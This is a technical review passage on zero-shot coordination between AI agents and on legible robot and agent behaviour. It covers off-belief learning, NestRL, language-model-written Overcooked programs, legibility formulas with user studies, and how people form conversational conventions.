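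Even with a complete list, several incompatible policies can tie for the best score. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* gives an example with two levers and two rounds. The players gain a point when they pull the same lever and lose one when they don't, and each sees the other's choice after the first round. The first round is a guess, worth 0 on average. If they match, they can secure a point in the second round by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they don't match, they guess again. Either rule is therefore worth half a point on average, and Other-Play ranks them equally. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they lose a point after every first-round match, for an average of −0.5.

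The paper's remedy is to train several policies and choose among them with a fixed formula, in this case a neural network with random settings. This brought scores between strangers close to the best possible. However, both designers must use the same random network, so they still need an arbitrary convention between themselves. The paper calls this unsatisfactory and favors a tie-breaker that people find natural, such as simplicity. For example, two friends who had met by luck at Luigi's would presumably both go back there.

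### Reading past moves as if they were random

Off-belief learning interrupts the process at a different point, where Bob learns what Alice's signal means. Each player interprets everything that has happened so far as if a fixed policy, π₀, had produced it. For the rest of the game, the player assumes that everyone will follow the new policy being learned, π₁. The value of a position is then

V(h) = the average of V^π₁(s) over situations s drawn from B_π₀(h).

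Here h is what the player has observed, B_π₀(h) gives the probability of each possible situation if everybody had followed π₀ up to now, and V^π₁(s) is the expected score from situation s if everybody follows π₁ afterwards.

Let π₀ be random play. A random Alice lights the bulb as often for cats as for dogs, so Bob learns nothing from a lit bulb. He would score 0 on average by guessing, so he takes the half point instead. If Alice removes the barrier, Bob can see the pet whatever her reasons were, and the team makes 10 − 5 = 5 points. Alice therefore compares 0.5 for the bulb, 1 for ending the game and 5 for the barrier. Hu and colleagues found that agents trained this way removed the barrier and scored 5 with strangers as well as with their own partners.

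The assumption about future play matters as much as the one about past play. An agent that learns a best response to a random partner expects Bob to keep guessing at random after he has seen the pet. It therefore expects no benefit from giving up points to remove the barrier, and in the experiment such agents ended the game for 1 point.

Off-belief learning has no lean to amplify, because π₀ fixes every agent's beliefs before training begins. Those beliefs determine the value of each possible last move, and therefore which one an agent chooses. That choice determines the move before it, and so on back to the start. Hu and colleagues prove that each π₀ leads to exactly one π₁, once the designer has set how strongly the policy should favour better actions.

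The resulting policy is "grounded", meaning that it relies only on what the rules guarantee. In Hanabi, a hint that a card is green means that the card is green, and the holder infers nothing about whether to play it. To bring inference back, the designer trains a second level that takes the first-level policy as its π₀. A second-level player assumes that the partner chose a hint because it was useful. A third level builds on the second, and so on. These were the average scores in the 2021 experiments, where the human proxy is a program that imitates games played by people online:

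| Method | With its own copy | With other runs | With the human proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

A team can score nearly 21 points without any conventions. The first added step of inference produced most of the improvement with the human proxy, and the next two steps together added less than a point.

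Off-belief learning relies on players taking turns. If two friends choose a restaurant at the same moment, there are no past moves to reinterpret, and the method becomes ordinary self-play. A designer can avoid this by having the friends choose one after the other, with the first choice hidden until both have chosen, but the order may change the resulting policy. Off-belief learning also needs a simulator that can replay invented situations, and each level requires another round of training. In the pet game, separate runs diverged again at higher levels because small errors in one level grow in the next. Unlike people, the agents do not adjust to a partner during a game.

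A simpler remedy, which needs neither a list of symmetries nor levels, is to enlarge the small bonus that many learning algorithms already use to keep choices varied. The bonus increases with the entropy of the action probabilities, so it pushes a 52–48 preference back towards 50–50. If this push is stronger than the reinforcement, the preference never grows. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) proves that above some finite size of bonus, idealised training leads to the same policy from any starting point. After training, the agent takes the action it rates highest.

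One of their examples is a game with three actions. The players score 2 if both choose the first action or both choose the second, −2 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and 1 if either chooses the third. Agents trained by self-play settle on the first or the second, so a population of them averages 0 when paired with one another. With a large enough bonus, agents from every training run favour the third action and score 1. But in some games a bonus that large makes agents play very badly, as Forkel and colleagues report for a toy game and the card game Yokai.

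Agreement between runs also doesn't guarantee agreement with people. In Hanabi, high-entropy agents from different runs all converged on one convention, but not a human one. They averaged 24.43 with one another and only 11.64 with bots trained on human games, according to *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*.

### Training one level at a time

Off-belief learning fixes how an agent interprets the past, whereas *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) fixes the agent's partners. The researchers used a version of Overcooked in which two cooks must make one of three salads. Each salad needs one ingredient from each side of a divider, so the cooks have to settle on the same recipe without speaking. As a baseline, the researchers trained pairs of agents together with a standard learning method. These agents succeeded in 100 per cent of trials with their training partners and 18.75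 per cent with new partners.

Different favourite recipes cannot explain all of that drop. If the recipe had been the only obstacle, and each run had been equally likely to settle on any of the three, agents from different runs would have succeeded about a third of the time. Biswas and colleagues also paired agents that had settled on the same salad, and these pairs often failed too. Agents trained together had evidently come to depend on details of each other's behaviour unrelated to the recipe.

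In nested training, each agent learns with partners whose behaviour is fixed, so two learners never adapt to each other. The level-0 agents are three hand-written cooks, each of which makes one particular salad whatever its partner does. A level-1 agent trains with all three and learns to wait, and in 85.5 per cent of episodes it committed to a recipe after its partner did. The researchers then freeze ten level-1 agents and train a level-2 agent with them. Because these partners tend to wait, the level-2 agent learns to go first, which it did in 79.6 per cent of episodes. This training order settles who adapts to whom, which was left open in the restaurant game, where two followers missed each other every evening.

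A theorem in the paper states when this procedure keeps private signals out. It defines a signalling convention as a solution that relies on an arbitrary behaviour irrelevant to the task and fails with every other solution. It then assumes that

- the level-0 policies contain no such convention;
- each new agent earns the most it can, on average, with at least two policies from the level below, and some policy exists that is a best solution with each of them;
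- the lower-level policies stay frozen.

The proof works upward level by level. If one policy can do as well as possible with every partner, then any policy with the highest average score across partners must also do as well as possible with each of them. An agent that relied on a signalling convention would fail with any partner who didn't share it. The level-1 agent's partners are all level-0 and share no such convention with it, so it cannot rely on one. The same argument applies at each higher level.

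Much of the conclusion follows directly from the assumptions and the definition. An agent that works perfectly with two different partners cannot have a convention that excludes everyone else, so the theorem does not rule out habits that some partners share and others don't. The second assumption is also hard to meet. In the restaurant game, no policy is a best response to both the Luigi's-goer and the Fabio's-goer, because the agent has to guess on the first evening. The salad kitchen comes closer to meeting the assumption, since an agent can watch which ingredient its partner picks up before it commits.

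In the experiments, the success rates of agents from nested training fell by 4.9 to 27.7 percentage points with new partners, compared with 81.25 points for agents trained together. These figures are not quite comparable, because the new partners in the nested tests had themselves learned to adapt, whereas the jointly trained agents were paired with rigid agents from other joint training runs. A fairer test kept the partners the same and changed only the training. With unfamiliar adaptive partners, six kinds of agent succeeded 35 to 63 per cent of the time after training with the fixed cooks alone, and 68 to 92 per cent of the time after nested training. Human partners also did better with the NestRL agent, as 25 participants completed 79.6 per cent of their dishes with it and 52.0 per cent with the strongest rival.

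### Programs written for strangers

*OvercookedV2* attributes most failures with unfamiliar partners in the original Overcooked to situations the agents had never met in training, rather than to private conventions. The new version therefore makes cooks communicate by changing the recipe at random and letting only one cook see it. In two "demonstration" kitchens, that cook can show the recipe by putting the right ingredient in a shared pot. In two "button" kitchens, pressing a button displays the recipe but deducts 5 points. In two "signal" kitchens, the partners must work out a code during play, guided only by whether a delivery earns or loses 20 points.

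Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues used this benchmark in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (November 2026). They gave language models the rules, ordinary programming tools and up to two hours to write a program that would play well with independently written partners, instead of training a neural network on the game. Each model did this six times, in separate sessions with differently worded instructions. It could test its program with a copy or with partners it wrote itself, but it had no access to the internet, the game's source code or the other sessions. The program played without the model's help during games. The table gives average scores for two of the models and for earlier methods.

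| Kitchen | Self-play agents, own copy | Self-play agents, other runs | Best earlier method, other runs | GPT-6 Astra, other runs | Claude Fable 5.1, other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, simple | 172 | 36 | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Demonstration, wide | 195 | 40 | 62 | 211 | 203 |
| Button, simple | 154 | −55 | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Button, ring | 164 | −12 | 83 | 150 | 130 |
| Signals, simple | 145 | −81 | 7 | 155 | 172 |
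| Signals, wide | 194 | −30 | 23 | 177 | 218 |

The best earlier method differed from kitchen to kitchen. Training from a wide range of starting situations came first in the simple demonstration kitchen, with 112 points, but scored −55 in the simple signal kitchen. Familiarity with a kitchen evidently doesn't give agents a way to agree on a code. Other-Play also scored below zero in the simple signal kitchen, with −3.

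The programs for the signal kitchens show how agents can agree on a convention. In a program by Claude Fable 5.1, the cook who knows the recipe always stands on the left facing left for one recipe and on the right facing right for the other. The other cook starts with 17 possible explanations of its partner's behaviour, including that it means nothing. After each delivery, it updates their probabilities based on how the partner's behaviour changed. In another program by the same model, the informed cook also adapts, trying a different arrangement of markers if the signal is complete but the pot stays empty for 20 steps.

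Results were similar in Yokai, a cooperative game in which players look at face-down cards and move them to group them by colour. With nine cards and perfect memory, self-play agents averaged 7.5 when paired with copies of themselves and 1.6 when paired with agents from other training runs. Paired across runs, Other-Play agents scored 4.8, off-belief learning agents 2.8, and GPT-6 Astra's programs 7.3. In a harder version with imperfect memory, programs by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 6.9 with one another. Human pairs averaged 5.7 in that version, though over only 25 games.

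Two sessions of the same model share everything it learned from its training data, so they are less independent than two strangers. Chirra and colleagues therefore questioned the models about Overcooked V2. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens. The two Claude models they asked named all six but could not reproduce any layout exactly. In two new kitchens that the researchers designed, self-play agents scored 90 and 80 with copies of themselves but 31 and 36 with agents from other runs. GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 74 and 81 with copies of themselves and 66 and 77 with programs from other runs.

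Memorised solutions thus explain little of the result. A shared sense of what is natural, such as that standing on the left goes with the first recipe, may explain more. People rely on similar common ground, so this needn't count against the method. But success between programs then depends partly on background the models share with one another, and the result doesn't show how much of it they share with a human partner.

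### Ability and objective

Chirra and colleagues also changed the goal while keeping the model, the tools and the time limit the same. In one set of sessions, the model had to maximise a program's score when playing with a copy of itself, and the researchers kept the version that scored highest. In the other, the model had to maximise the program's score with independently written partners. It could not measure that score during the sessions, so it chose the version it judged best.

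When the goal was self-play, models that ranked higher on a general index of ability wrote programs that scored higher with copies of themselves but lost more points when they were paired with strangers. When the goal was to work with strangers, the stronger models' programs did better with strangers. Greater ability therefore produced more private conventions only when the goal rewarded them.

Weaker models had particular trouble writing programs that worked with unfamiliar partners. Some of their programs, written for the self-play goal, scored higher with their own copies than stronger models' programs scored with unfamiliar partners. The weaker models could evidently write a program that cooked competently, but not one that unfamiliar partners could work with. Part of the skill seems to be imagining partners unlike oneself. Claude Fable 5.1, for instance, wrote alternative partners and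 tested its program against them.

If the pattern holds more widely, developers who reward agents only for teamwork with their own copies will get agents that outsiders find harder to work with as models improve. But the experiment changed an instruction and a selection rule, not how the models were trained. It shows that a capable model can write for strangers when asked, but not whether it would do so unasked. The strangers were also programs written by other capable models, and these programs react as fast as the game allows.

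A language model that cooperated well with fully capable partners did much worse when it had to discover its partners' limits. Biswas and colleagues had the model, GPT-6.1 Sol, play their salad game without any training on it. With adaptive partners who could make every salad, it succeeded in 89 per cent of episodes, against 82 per cent for the NestRL agent. In a larger kitchen, where each partner could make only two of the six salads, it succeeded in 33 per cent, against 77 per cent for the NestRL agent. The NestRL agent had learned to pick up an ingredient, watch how its partner reacted and change recipe if necessary. The language model improved from 16 to 46 per cent over five episodes with the same partner, so it learned what the partner could do, but slowly.

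When Chirra and colleagues paired programs written by different models, scores tended to be highest between programs from the most capable models, and the best pair was GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1. This supports one premise of the argument that capable agents will avoid weaker partners, that the joint return rises with the partner's ability. However, the programs didn't choose their partners, and the two models in the best pair come from rival companies, so neither program was paired with one from its own model family.

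The high scores may also reflect skill more than shared habits. In nine-card Yokai with perfect memory, programs by GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the weaker models, averaged 1.5 points with their own copies. A low score for a pair that includes one of them would be weak evidence that the partners' conventions clash. Comparing each mixed pair's score with the weaker program's score with its own copy would separate the two explanations, as the definition of a convention requires.

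## Actions that show what an agent is about to do

A stranger playing Hanabi can't know that a hint about the fifth colour means "discard". But many actions need no agreed code, because people can infer a goal from how someone pursues it. For example, someone who reaches straight for a cup will probably pick it up. An agent can use these inferences to make itself understood by partners who have never seen it before.

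In research on robot arms, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished legible motion, which reveals an unknown goal early, from predictable motion, which matches what someone who knows the goal expects. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare predictable motion to the quick handwriting people use in a diary, which their friends would expect, and legible motion to the more careful handwriting they use when a stranger has to read it.

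### The observer model

Let ξ be a path from a starting point S to a goal G. Its cost, C[ξ], measures whatever the observer thinks the robot is trying to keep low, such as the length of the path. The most predictable path is the cheapest one. Since a slightly longer path would hardly astonish anyone, the model gives every path some probability, which falls exponentially with its cost:

P(ξ | G) ∝ exp(−C[ξ]).

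The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Each extra unit of cost divides a path's probability by about 2.7.

An observer who doesn't know the goal has to reason backwards, from the path to the goal. Suppose the robot has moved from S to its present position Q along the path ξ_S→Q. By Bayes' rule,

P(G | ξ_S→Q) ∝ P(ξ_S→Q | G) · P(G),

where P(G) is how probable the observer considered G beforehand. The term P(ξ_S→Q | G) is the share of all paths to G, weighted by their probabilities, that begin with this stretch. There are infinitely many such paths, so Dragan and Srinivasa approximate the sums using only the cheapest path in each. This gives

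P(G | ξ_S→Q) = (1/Z) · P(G) · exp(−C[ξ_S→Q] − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S)).

V_G(Q) is the lowest possible cost of a path from Q to G, V_G(S) is the lowest possible cost from the start to G, and Z makes the probabilities of all the possible goals add up to 1. For each goal, the formula compares the lowest-cost path that includes the stretch already covered with the lowest-cost path from the start. A goal becomes less probable if the robot's path so far would be a detour on the way to it.

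The legibility score is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal, G*, over the whole movement:

legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | ξ_S→ξ(t)) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt.

Here ξ(t) is the robot's position at time t and f(t) is a weight. A common choice is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement, so a correct belief counts most at the start and not at all at the end, when the hand has already reached the cup.

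### Two cups

Suppose a robot hand starts at the edge of a table. Two cups stand 24 cm further in, one 7 cm to the left of the hand and the other 7 cm to the right. The robot is going to pick up the cup on the right, and the straight path to it is 25 cm long. The observer considers both cups equally likely targets and judges how efficient a path is by its length in centimetres.

Both cups are equally far from the start, and the distance already covered is the same whichever cup is the goal, so these terms cancel. The observer's belief depends only on how far the hand now is from each cup:

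P(right cup) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d_left − d_right))).

With an exaggerated start, the hand first moves to a point 4 cm to the right and 3 cm further in, then goes straight to the cup. The table compares the two movements after the hand has travelled 5 cm. The scores in the last row are calculated assuming that both movements take the same time.

| | Straight start | Exaggerated start |
|---|---|---|
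| Distance to right cup after 5 cm | 20.0 cm | 21.2 cm |
| Distance to left cup after 5 cm | 21.0 cm | 23.7 cm |
| Belief that the goal is the right cup | 72% | 92% |
| Length of the whole path | 25.0 cm | 26.2 cm |
| Legibility score | 0.80 | 0.89 |

After 5 cm, the hand with the exaggerated start is further from its goal, but the observer is more certain of the goal. The exaggeration lengthens the path by 1.2 cm, or about 5 per cent. It also makes the movement less predictable, since an observer who already knew the goal would consider the straight path 3.4 times as probable.

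If the whole reach takes one second, the observer becomes 92 per cent sure after about 0.2 seconds with the exaggerated start and after 0.4 seconds with the straight one. Gaining that extra 0.2 seconds can allow a partner who reacts slowly to start on time.

### Why exaggeration needs a limit

According to the formula, the robot should exaggerate much more. If the hand slid 30 cm to the right along the edge of the table, it would be further from the right cup than when it set off. The formula would still put the probability of that cup at 99.998 per cent, because the left cup would be even further away. A person would be more likely to think the robot was reaching for neither cup or had broken down. The model excludes both possibilities, since the probabilities of the two cups must add up to 1.

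Dragan and Srinivasa therefore set a maximum cost, C[ξ] ≤ β, and look for the most legible path within that limit. In the example, a limit of 27 cm would allow the small bend but not the 30 cm slide, which makes the whole path 63 cm long.

To find out where exaggeration stops helping, the researchers showed 297 people slow videos of a dot moving towards one of two goals. Each person saw one of seven paths, ranging from the most efficient to one with β = 320 (β is based on squared speed, not measured in centimetres), and stopped the video when they recognised the goal. On average, people gave the earliest correct answers at β = 40. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, results did not get significantly worse at higher values, because most people answered right at the start, before the dot's detour could confuse them. In a follow-up, 90 people had to watch exactly half the movement before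 answering. They were more confident and more often right at β = 40 than at 320, and those who saw the largest detour more often suspected that the dot was heading for neither goal.

### Making tea with a robot

Video studies test whether people can guess a robot's goal, but not whether this helps them work with the robot. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people fill tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot fetched one of four coloured cups, and the person had to recognise which one and gather the matching ingredients from coloured bins. Everyone worked with three versions of the robot, in varying order, without being told that the versions moved differently. One moved predictably, one legibly, and one "functionally", meaning that it reached the cup without hitting anything but could take a roundabout path.

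The researchers measured how long people took to recognise the cup when two possible cups stood close together. Legible motion cut this time by 33 per cent compared with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster with it. When the cups stood far apart, the two kinds of motion did equally well, as expected from the formula, because a straight path is then clear enough. People took by far the longest with functional motion. But the researchers had picked the least legible of several functional paths for the test, so that comparison exaggerates how badly an ordinary motion planner would do.

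The benefit was less clear in the time taken to finish the order. With legible motion, this time was lower for 15 of the 18 people, but the average difference from predictable motion was not statistically significant. In videos of the sessions, some people started early and then looked back at the robot to check their guess. A partner may need to trust a signal to get its full benefit.

Twelve participants preferred the legible version. They also tended to rate it closer to what they had expected, although it took a less direct path. When 16 other people only watched videos and didn't have to guess the goal, about 70 per cent chose the predictable motion as the one they expected. People who had worked with the robot seem to have mistaken motion that was easy to work with for motion they would have foreseen. Ratings are therefore a poor way to tell legibility from predictability.

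### Do the scores agree with people?

A formula for legibility is useful only if it ranks movements roughly as people do. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, compared ten scoring methods on eight movements of a real robot arm. They designed the movements by hand to avoid favouring any method. They stopped videos of each movement after 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the path and asked 640 people which of three objects the robot was reaching for.

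The methods' scores were only moderately related to how often people guessed correctly, with most rank correlations around 0.5 in size (1 would mean the same ranking). Several correlations were negative. Those methods subtract points for long paths, but people guess better the more of a path they have seen. Only one method matched people closely, and its score is calculated from guesses that people provide. The researchers did not tune any of the methods to these scenes, which may explain part of the mismatch. Even so, maximising one of these scores does not guarantee that a robot becomes easier to read.

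The more objects there are, the less room the robot has to signal its goal by exaggerating its motion. Dragan and Srinivasa point out that when several possible goals stand in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, because a bend to either side would suggest a neighbour.

*Through the Clutter* (Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues, 2024) tested how clutter affects people's ability to guess what a robot is reaching for. In the study, 40 people watched real robots reach for one of 5 evenly spaced objects or one of 20 crowded ones. The robots paused twice on the way so that people could rank their guesses. People's first guesses were significantly further from the true target in the crowded scene. The study also compared two motion planners. One was based on the method that Wallkotter and colleagues had recommended as the best practical choice, and the other pushed the robot's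 hand away from every object except the target. How well people guessed did not differ significantly between the planners with 5 objects, but with 20, people guessed significantly better with the second planner. A method's success in a tidy scene is therefore weak evidence that it will work on a real workbench.

Many participants nevertheless complained about sharp turns and asked for smoother or straighter movements.

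### When the robot has a record

People also take into account how well an agent has done so far. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a robot arm that put coloured shapes into matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could push the arm towards the right hole at any time. Without correction, the robot would have succeeded in 75 per cent of attempts for half the participants and 25 per cent for the others. Its movements were legible, predictable or deliberately misleading. In the misleading movements, the arm first headed towards holes it was not going to use.

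People corrected the competent robot earlier than the incompetent one, although the researchers had expected them to trust the competent robot and correct it late. With legible motion, people stepped in when the competent robot had 16 per cent of its path left, compared with 4 per cent for the incompetent robot. They failed to correct 2.8 per cent of the competent robot's mistakes and 11.3 per cent of the incompetent robot's. They also interrupted 9.8 per cent of the competent robot's good attempts, compared with 2.0 per cent of the incompetent robot's.

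Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. Effort may also have mattered, since the incompetent robot needed 48 corrections in 64 attempts and the competent one only 16.

Legibility had no significant effect on how accurately people judged whether to step in. The study had only ten people for each combination of competence and motion, so it could have missed a modest effect. People also had little reason to judge early, because a push near the end still put the shape in the right hole. In the tea task, by contrast, an early guess let people start their own work. Legible motion is worth its extra length mainly when the partner has a use for the information before the movement ends.

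### From movements to plans

Most agents make a series of separate decisions instead of moving an arm through space, but the same reasoning applies to them, with the effort a plan takes in place of the effort a path takes. Suppose a cook is going to make either tomato and onion soup or tomato and mushroom soup, and the ingredients can go into the pot in any order. Fetching a tomato first doesn't show a partner which soup the cook is making, whereas fetching a mushroom first does, and takes no longer. A cook who always started with the tomato would be more predictable to a partner who knew the recipe, but less legible to one who didn't. An agent can sometimes become more legible with no extra effort by doing a distinctive step earlier.

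Ordinary planning programs need only small changes to produce legible plans. They usually search with a heuristic, an estimate of how far each situation is from the goal. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) describes a method that finds more legible plans by guiding the search with a weighted average of several heuristics, one for each goal the observer might consider.

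Observer-aware planning is more general. It adds the observer's beliefs to the description of the task and rewards the agent for its effect on them. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) uses separate rewards for legibility, predictability and explicability. The legibility reward is high when the observer is right about the agent's goal, and the predictability reward is high when the observer can foresee the next action or the next situation. The explicability reward is high when the behaviour makes sense given what the observer believes about the agent and its surroundings.

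An explicable plan may differ from the best one because the agent and the observer know different things. If only the agent can see oil on the kitchen floor, walking around it is sensible but may puzzle a human partner. The agent can take another route that makes sense to both of them, or it can point out the oil.

The 2025 work deals with observers who miss part of what happens. In one problem only three cells of a maze are visible, and in another the observer sees each step with a probability of one half. A detour through a hidden corridor communicates nothing, so an agent has to signal where the observer can see it. The researchers also found that rewarding legibility alone could make it hard for their program to find a plan that reached the goal. They solved this by adding the reward that the observer assumes the agent is pursuing. They calculated the observer's beliefs from a formula,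 so these tests don't show what a person would have inferred.

An agent can also show what it thinks its partner wants. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied robot arms that help people with motor impairments pick things up. The user steers with a joystick while the robot estimates which object they want and helps move the arm towards it. If a tissue and a cup lie in the same direction, the user can't tell from a straight movement whether the robot has understood, and keeps steering just in case.

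Liu and colleagues score each small movement *a* by

log π(a | θ*) − log max π(a | θ),

where θ* is the object the robot thinks the user wants, the maximum is over all the other objects θ, and π(a | θ) is how likely a user who wanted that object would be to make this movement. The score is positive if the movement fits θ* better than any rival. The robot weighs this score against progress towards the object. It takes more control only when it is at least 60 per cent confident and fairly close, and finishes the job alone if the user lets go of the joystick. In tests with 20 people in a simulation and 15 with a real arm, users understood the robot's beliefs better and steered less than with ordinary assistance. Since the score needs no complete path, the robot can respond as the user changes course.

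### If the agent is wrong about its observer

All these methods assume that the agent knows which goals the observer is considering, what the observer expects it to minimise, and what the observer can see, but any of these assumptions can be wrong.

An early failure concerned the cost C, because a path that is efficient by the agent's own measure may not look efficient to other people. Dragan and Srinivasa showed 432 people videos of a dot, a robot and a human hand, each reaching for one of two objects. The legible versions led to earlier correct guesses overall, though the effect was small. For the dot and the hand, people judged the predictable versions to be closer to what they had expected, but for the robot they did not. The researchers then asked five more people how they thought the robot would move and got five different answers. One person thought that its large hand would have to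 avoid the other object, and another thought that it could move only one joint at a time.

The agent can also signal something its partner already knows. Someone who meets a robot in a corridor can already see which end it is heading for, but needs to know which side it will pass on. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026), 45 people walked up and down a hallway, putting stickers on a board at each end, while a robot came the other way. People walked more smoothly when the robot signalled its passing side instead of its destination, particularly when it updated that choice as they moved. They also found the robot more competent and less tiring to deal with.

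A second study, with another 45 people, looked at distraction. Goyal and colleagues represent inattention by a number λ that divides every cost in the observer model, so a larger λ makes the goals harder for the observer to tell apart. In the two-cup example, an observer with λ = 4 would be only 56 per cent sure of the goal after 5 cm of the straight path and 65 per cent sure after the exaggerated start, compared with 72 and 92 per cent for the attentive observer. For the distracted observer to be 92 per cent sure when the hand was 3 cm in from the edge, the hand would have to be about 22 cm to the right, three times as far out as the cup. The path would grow to 48 cm, and an attentive person would probably wonder whether the robot was reaching for either cup.

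By this calculation, exaggerating a motion is an inefficient way to reach someone who isn't paying attention. The hallway results are more encouraging, since legible motion still helped distracted people walk smoothly, although it did not consistently improve their ratings of the robot. Passing someone in a corridor is simpler than choosing between neighbouring cups, because there are only two sides to pass on and the person has to notice the robot sooner or later.

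How legible a movement is also depends on where the observer is. Someone sitting at the end of the table, in line with the two cups, sees one behind the other and can barely see a bend to the right. In a second experiment, Wallkotter and colleagues showed 102 people simulated movements from three camera angles and found that the angle affected how often they guessed the goal. Eight of the ten scoring methods ignore the angle. One that accounts for it projects the path and the objects onto the observer's field of view before calculating legibility. It still did worse in this experiment than several simpler methods, because it uses Dragan and Srinivasa's formula, which wrongly scored the straighter of the two movements higher. A single bend may not be legible to everyone around a table, and *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) extends the same observer model to planning for more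 than one observer.

A robot could instead learn from people what they find legible. *SLOT-V* (Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) trained a neural network to predict which goal an observer will infer from a robot's path. The network also worked in scenes with new positions and numbers of objects. The method is meant to learn from the kind of guesses that researchers already collect when they test robots, but in these experiments the training labels came from existing scoring formulas. The network therefore learned to imitate formulas that agree only moderately with human guesses, and the experiments don't show whether it can do better when trained on real ones.

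People can also learn to anticipate a robot's movements. Dragan and Srinivasa report preliminary results in which people got better at this as they became familiar with the robot. Familiarity helped with motion based on squared speed, which follows fairly direct paths, but its benefit was severely limited when the robot moved less naturally.

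## Conventions that people use and can learn quickly

A person who can't read an agent's behaviour at first may still learn what it means. In Hanabi, a team that takes every hint literally can score about 21 of the 25 points, and most of the remaining points depend on conventions that both players know. But a pair plays badly while one partner is still learning, so the convention that eventually scores highest isn't always the best one to use.

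### When a better convention is worth learning

Suppose an agent can use either of two conventions with a person. Convention A pays 10 points a round once the person knows it, but it takes 20 rounds to learn, and those rounds pay only 2 points each. Convention B pays 8 points a round after two learning rounds at 2 points each. After *n* rounds, where *n* is at least 20, the totals are

A: 20 × 2 + 10(*n* − 20) = 10*n* − 160

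B: 2 × 2 + 8(*n* − 2) = 8*n* − 12.

Both totals reach 580 after round 74, so A is ahead only from round 75. The person has learned A by round 20, but A is then 108 points behind and catches up by only 2 points a round. An experimenter who tested only well-practised pairs would still pick A.

The better choice also depends on how long each person stays. The table compares 300 rounds with one person to 300 rounds split among ten people, each of whom has to learn the convention from the beginning.

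| | One person, 300 rounds | Ten people, 30 rounds each |
|---|---|---|
| Convention A | 2,840 | 1,400 |
| Convention B | 2,388 | 2,280 |

If people have the same chance of leaving after every round, A is better only when they stay for more than about 63 rounds on average. This threshold is lower than 74 because the few people who stay for a very long time gain so much from A. A help desk agent should therefore use B, since most people stay for only a few rounds, even if A would suit a colleague who works with the agent for years.

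A person can learn a published convention once and then use it with every partner who knows it. If all ten people had learned A beforehand, they would earn 3,000 points with the agent, though they would still have spent time learning it elsewhere.

Updates to the agent make even people who keep working with it start learning again. Someone who knows B and has to switch to A needs 80 rounds to recover the loss. If the developers changed to another convention like A every 50 rounds, this person would earn 340 points every 50 rounds, compared with 400 from staying with B.

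*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) raises a similar problem with systems that advise people. An update can make the system more accurate but the team less accurate, because users have learned when to rely on the old version. Suppose a program reads 80 printed forms correctly and 20 handwritten forms incorrectly. Its user checks the handwritten ones, so the team makes no mistakes. A new version reads all the handwritten forms correctly but gets 10 printed ones wrong. The program's accuracy has risen from 80 to 90 per cent, but the user still checks only the handwritten forms, so the team's accuracy falls from 100 to 90 per cent. Developers can look for this problem before a release by counting how many of the old version's correct answers the new one keeps, in this case 70 out of 80.

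### How people shorten what they say

Psychologists study how conventions form by asking pairs of people to describe the same unfamiliar pictures to each other repeatedly. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) used tangrams, which are abstract figures made of simple shapes. In their account, a speaker describes a figure, and the partner accepts the description by letting the conversation move on. Otherwise, they repair, expand or replace it together. They try to keep their joint effort low, so a speaker may use extra words to save the partner trouble.

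Conversation partners quickly shorten their descriptions. *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) reports on a pair who needed 54 words and six turns to identify a figure in the first round, 11 words and two turns in the third, and four words and two turns in the sixth. People who have not heard the earlier rounds often can't understand such short labels, so people, like self-play agents, develop private conventions. But when Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark replaced the listener with a newcomer, speakers went back to longer descriptions, and misunderstandings remained rare. Self-play agents, in contrast, keep using their private code with strangers.

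Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, explain why speakers shorten their descriptions with a model of a speaker who is unsure what words mean to the listener. Suppose there are two figures and two words, and the speaker thinks each word has a 55 per cent chance of suggesting the right figure to the listener, and otherwise suggests the wrong one. A single word then misleads the listener 45 per cent of the time. Using both misleads the listener only if both suggest the wrong figure, about 20 per cent of the time (0.45 × 0.45). About half the time the words contradict each other and the listener learns nothing, but in the model this is less harmful than a false belief. So the longer description is worth the effort at first. Each time the listener chooses correctly, the speaker becomes more confident in both words, until one is enough.

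Feedback seems to matter more than repetition in getting speakers to shorten their descriptions. Hawkins and colleagues cite older experiments in which speakers did this even though the listener could not speak, as long as they could see the listener choosing correctly. If the listener kept making mistakes, the descriptions stayed long. People who repeatedly described the same pictures for an imagined later reader did not shorten their descriptions at all.

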